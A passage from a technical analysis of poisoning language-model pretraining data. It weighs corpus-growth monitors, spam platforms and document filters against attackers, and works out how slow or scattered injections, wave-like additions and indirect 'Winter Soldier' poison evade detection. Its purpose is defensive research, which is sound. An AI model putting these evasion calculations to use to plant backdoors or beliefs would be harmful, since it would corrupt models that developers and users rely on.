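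| Documents in the source | Extra documents needed for a score of 4 | Score if an attacker adds 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 250 | 4 |
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.005 |
| 2.14 billion (one monthly crawl) | 428 million | 0.000002 |

So 250 documents would set off the alarm only in a source with fewer than about 1,250. That limit rises to about 6,250 documents for a steadier source with a σ of 1%, and falls to about 210 for a forum with a σ of 30%. A site that has not changed for years has a σ close to zero, so a single new page would produce a very large score. A monitor therefore needs a minimum value for σ, or it will flag every old blog whose owner posts again.

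Most websites have fewer than 1,250 pages, so an attacker who put all 250 documents on one of them would be easy to spot. If the attacker instead added one page to each of 250 sites with 100 pages, each site would grow by 1%, for a score of about 0.2. The combined growth of the 250 sites would score about 3.1 if they normally varied independently of one another, but the observer would have to know which 250 sites to combine, out of tens of millions. Shared ownership or a common registration date might suggest which sites to group.

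A small attack can stand out if the observer counts something narrower than documents, such as individual strings. The count for a rare trigger might go from zero documents one month to 250 the next. However, new product names, usernames and error messages also appear every month, so the observer would have a very long list of new strings to check. An attacker who uses ordinary text as the trigger adds nothing to that list. The documents in the agentic experiments all shared a web address, which was part of the malicious command, so counting links to newly registered domains might expose such a campaign even when its wording varies.

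### Growth that stays under the limit

An attacker with more time can add a great deal of text without an unusual month. The cumulative sum test, which carries evidence forward from month to month, exists to catch this. Consider again the invented source whose log growth averages 0.01 a month with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker adds enough pages to raise the growth by 0.04 a month, so the average score is 0.8. With an allowance k of 0.5, the sum rises by 0.3 a month. If the limit h is 4, slightly more sensitive than the 5 used earlier, the alarm goes off in month 14:

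4 / (0.8 − 0.5) = 13.3 months

By then the source is 75% larger than it would otherwise have been. If it began with 100,000 documents, it now has about 201,000, of which the attacker added about 86,000. That is enough for more than 300 injections of 250 documents each. Random variation would trigger the alarm slightly earlier, after about 12 months on average by a standard approximation.

A lower limit would give an earlier warning, but even a limit of 4 produces many false alarms when the test is run widely. If growth followed a normal distribution, a clean source would set it off about once in 340 months, so a monitor watching a million hosts would get roughly 3,000 false alarms every month.

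The calculation assumes that the baseline stays fixed. If an observer instead recomputes the average from the last twelve months to keep up with ordinary drift, the average will gradually absorb the attacker's growth. The table compares the fixed and rolling baselines, leaving out random variation and keeping the standard deviation at 0.05.

| Month | Documents without the attack | Documents with the attack | Sum, fixed baseline | Sum, moving baseline |
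|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103,000 | 116,200 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 106,200 | 135,000 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 109,400 | 156,800 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 112,700 | 182,200 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 14 | 115,000 | 201,400 | 4.2 (alarm) | 0 |

With the moving baseline, the sum peaks at about 0.8 in the fifth month and then falls back to zero. After a year the monitor treats growth of 5% a month as normal, and the attacker can continue indefinitely or speed up again. Leaving flagged months out of the baseline guards against a sudden surge but doesn't help here, because the monitor never flags a month. Using the median instead of the average only delays the problem. The attack doesn't affect the median until about half of the twelve months are affected, and the sum peaks at 1.8.

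Security researchers have long known of this weakness. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like and report deviations from it. Because such a system learns from recent traffic, an attacker can send extra traffic during the learning period so that the later attack looks normal. In earlier tests by the same group, raising traffic volume by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker about a 50% chance of evading detection. They called the method "Boiling Frog", and in *Antidote* they developed a defence for that type of detector.

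Later work shows that such attacks do not always succeed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes experiments on a neural network detector that kept learning from industrial sensor readings. The attacker fed it readings that moved in small steps from the normal signal towards a false one. This worked when the total change was small. When it was large, either the false readings set off an alert or the detector began to raise alerts on clean data that the researchers had kept aside.

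A corpus monitor can apply the idea of a clean sample by keeping an old, fixed baseline and comparing it with the moving one. In the example, the fixed baseline would still raise the alarm in month 14. But ordinary drift will cause more false alarms as the baseline ages. A website's page count also has no natural limit that would expose a false value, the way a pressure reading is plainly wrong if it exceeds what the tank can hold.

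The clean sample must itself be free of poison. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that research on poisoned detectors in industry has focused more on detectors that keep learning during use than on contamination in the data they start with. Web monitors face the problem of contaminated starting data because nobody has a snapshot known to be free of poison.

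A distortion that rises and falls is even harder to detect than one that grows steadily. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports tests in four simulated environments where researchers gradually distorted what an AI system observed. The detection rate followed an S-shaped curve, with detectors almost always missing distortions below a certain strength and almost always catching those well above it. A steadily growing distortion produced a signal about 200 times the normal level, but the detectors could not distinguish one that rose and fell in a regular wave from normal variation.

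A website could show the same pattern if its owner published pages before one crawl and deleted them before the next. Its growth would average zero, and the cumulative sum would repeatedly fall back, but a corpus built from many snapshots would keep the pages from all of them. Counting the addresses that appear for the first time, instead of the total in each snapshot, would reveal this tactic.

### What the platforms can see

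At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, planting 250 documents through comments takes about 190,000 attempts, but the corpus owner receives only the 250 that survive. A company that filters spam for thousands of sites might see thousands of similar comments from the same accounts or network addresses within a few weeks.

Graf and colleagues suggest that such defences could have a wide effect because so many pages with comments run on WordPress. But many site owners run WordPress on their own servers, so no single organisation necessarily sees all the comments. Platforms also have no particular reason to consider AI training. They remove spam to protect their users, and a polite comment recommending a printer may not bother anyone.

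The figure of 190,000 may also be too low. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged about 37 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as the 250 documents. Nobody seems to have tested whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or the total amount of poisoned text, so an attacker might need many more short comments than long documents.

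Attackers who own their websites avoid the platforms. If 5.5% of their pages passed the filters, the same rate as for pages with planted comments, they would need about 4,500 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Spread over 100 domains, that is 45 pages each, an ordinary size for a small site. Domain registrars and hosting companies would be the only businesses able to notice, and 100 new domains is a small order for either.

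### Changing what a model prefers

Belief manipulation has no trigger, so the planted text has to compete with everything else in the corpus about the subject. Graf and colleagues measured its effect by training models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text from Dolma 3. They added short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then gave each model pairs of statements that were identical except for swapped company names, and recorded how often it assigned the attacker's version a higher probability. Finally, they instruction-tuned the models, training them further on example conversations that contained no poison.

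A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's version 52.5% of the time, close to chance. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added. The token counts in the second column are estimates based on the researchers' figure of about 40 training tokens per parameter.

| Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Added before instruction tuning | Added after instruction tuning |
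|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Before instruction tuning, even the smallest dose had a clear effect. Little of that effect remained after tuning, and using a hundred times more poison made almost no difference. The test used only 20 held-out comparisons per pair of companies, so a gap of two or three points could easily be noise. Exchanges without labels such as "Q" and "A", which look most like ordinary comments, had no effect on the largest model after tuning (−0.3 points).

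These results suggest that manipulating a model's beliefs is harder than planting a simple backdoor, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences and false facts survived the later training when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different conversations for that later training, which may explain why their results differ. All the models were small by current standards.

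The attacker's effort is easier to estimate. At 50 tokens each, 520,000 tokens would take about 10,000 comments, 40 times the 250 documents used in the backdoor experiments. If 0.13% of comments get through the filters, the attacker would have to submit about 8 million. Ten thousand new comparisons between the same two companies would also stand out to anyone counting text on that subject.

It is unclear whether the attacker would need still more poison for a larger corpus. Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share constant across model sizes, so their larger models also read more poison. Comparisons between models that read similar amounts suggest that the amount matters more than the share. The model with 65 million parameters read about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a share of 0.01%, and its preference moved by 9.5 points before tuning. The one with 709 million read about 284,000 at a share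 of 0.001%, and its preference moved by 11.1 points. Other pairs match less well, and the researchers did not design the experiment to test this. If the pattern held at larger scales, belief manipulation would also become harder to detect as corpora grew.

### Checking documents for poison

If the total reveals nothing, a developer can try to judge the documents themselves. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* warns that such filters would need near-perfect recall, which is the share of poisoned documents they catch. An attacker who needs 250 documents to survive a filter has to supply

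250 / (1 − recall)

With a recall of 90%, that is 2,500 documents, and with 99.9% it is 250,000.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more successful filters, designed for collections of images with captions. The filter is based on the idea that poisoned examples can each look normal but have to reinforce one another to change a model, which leaves patterns across the collection. For instance, the same phrase may recur in the captions of unrelated images, or an image may resemble others whose captions are about something else. The filter ranks every example on six measures of such patterns and removes those near the top of several rankings. Using it doesn't require knowing the attack or how much of the data is poisoned.

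In 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against a model trained on the filtered data. The filter did worse against attackers who knew how it worked, and it also removed data from collections that contained no poison.

Because the filter removes 5.4% of clean data, it would remove about 538 million of the 9.97 billion documents available to Olmo 3's developers. If 250 of the documents were poisoned, the filter would catch about 246, so roughly one in every 2.2 million removed documents would be poisoned. Reviewing all the removed documents by hand at ten minutes each would take about 50,000 years of full-time work.

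Deleting them unread is more realistic. Olmo 3's developers already discarded the lowest-rated 40% of every topic, so deleting another 5.4% would not leave them short of text. But Li and colleagues note that harmless examples of rare things can also get extreme scores, so deletion would probably remove a disproportionate share of the text in small languages and on unusual subjects.

The filter would force the attacker to submit more documents. At 98.4% recall, about 15,600 would be needed for 250 to survive. That would still score only 0.3 in a source of a million documents, but getting that many in through comments would take about 12 million attempts, which platforms would be much more likely to notice. These estimates assume that the filter would work as well on plain text, which Li and colleagues did not test. Most of its measures compare an image with its caption, so they could not be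 applied to plain text.

Results for text are less encouraging. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested several filters on the much smaller sets of questions and answers that companies use to adapt a finished model to a task. The poison encouraged the model to reveal questions that other people had contributed. The best filter had an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 0.378 out of a possible 1. Their standard set-up had 100 poisoned records among about 5,000 ordinary ones, so poison was far more common than it would be in a web corpus.

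Good test results can also depend on how the researchers made the poison. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined filters for systems that look up documents before answering a question. In a widely used test set, every poisoned passage begins with the exact question the attacker is targeting. When they deleted that question and changed nothing else, the share of poisoned passages that one published filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. At least 8 of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed used this form of poison. Twelve of the 21 did not report how often the filter would wrongly flag clean documents at the setting meant for use, and without that figure a developer cannot work out how much of a corpus they would lose.

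### Poison that never mentions its target

A filter or search may also look for the wrong thing, because poisoned text does not have to contain the behaviour it teaches. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Winter Soldier* with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that somebody had trained a model on their data. They chose a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and kept both out of the training data. They then used an optimisation program to write other text that would change a model in nearly the same way as training on the secret.

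Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to teach the model a secret response to a secret prompt. When given the prompt, the largest model favoured the response so strongly that the probability of this happening by chance was below 1 in 10⁵⁵. Its scores on standard tests did not fall. The amount of poison again mattered more than its share of the corpus. With about the same number of poisoned tokens each time, the correct token was among the model's 20 most likely guesses 25% of the time when the corpus had 5 billion or 10 billion tokens, and 20% of the time when it had 20 billion.

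Tracing a model's strange answer back to matching text does not work against indirect poisoning, because the corpus contains none. Counting documents about a subject would not help either, because the poison need not be about that subject. Records of where each document came from would still be useful, because if a site turned out to belong to an attacker, the developer could remove everything collected from it without understanding what the text was for.

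For now, this poison is easy to filter out. The optimised text was a jumble of unrelated words and fragments, and a publicly available quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. The researchers did not try to disguise it, leaving that to future work. They also inserted repeated copies of the same passages, most of which an ordinary curation pipeline would remove as duplicates. The secrets were short and meaningless, and nobody appears to have used the method to plant a belief or a harmful action.
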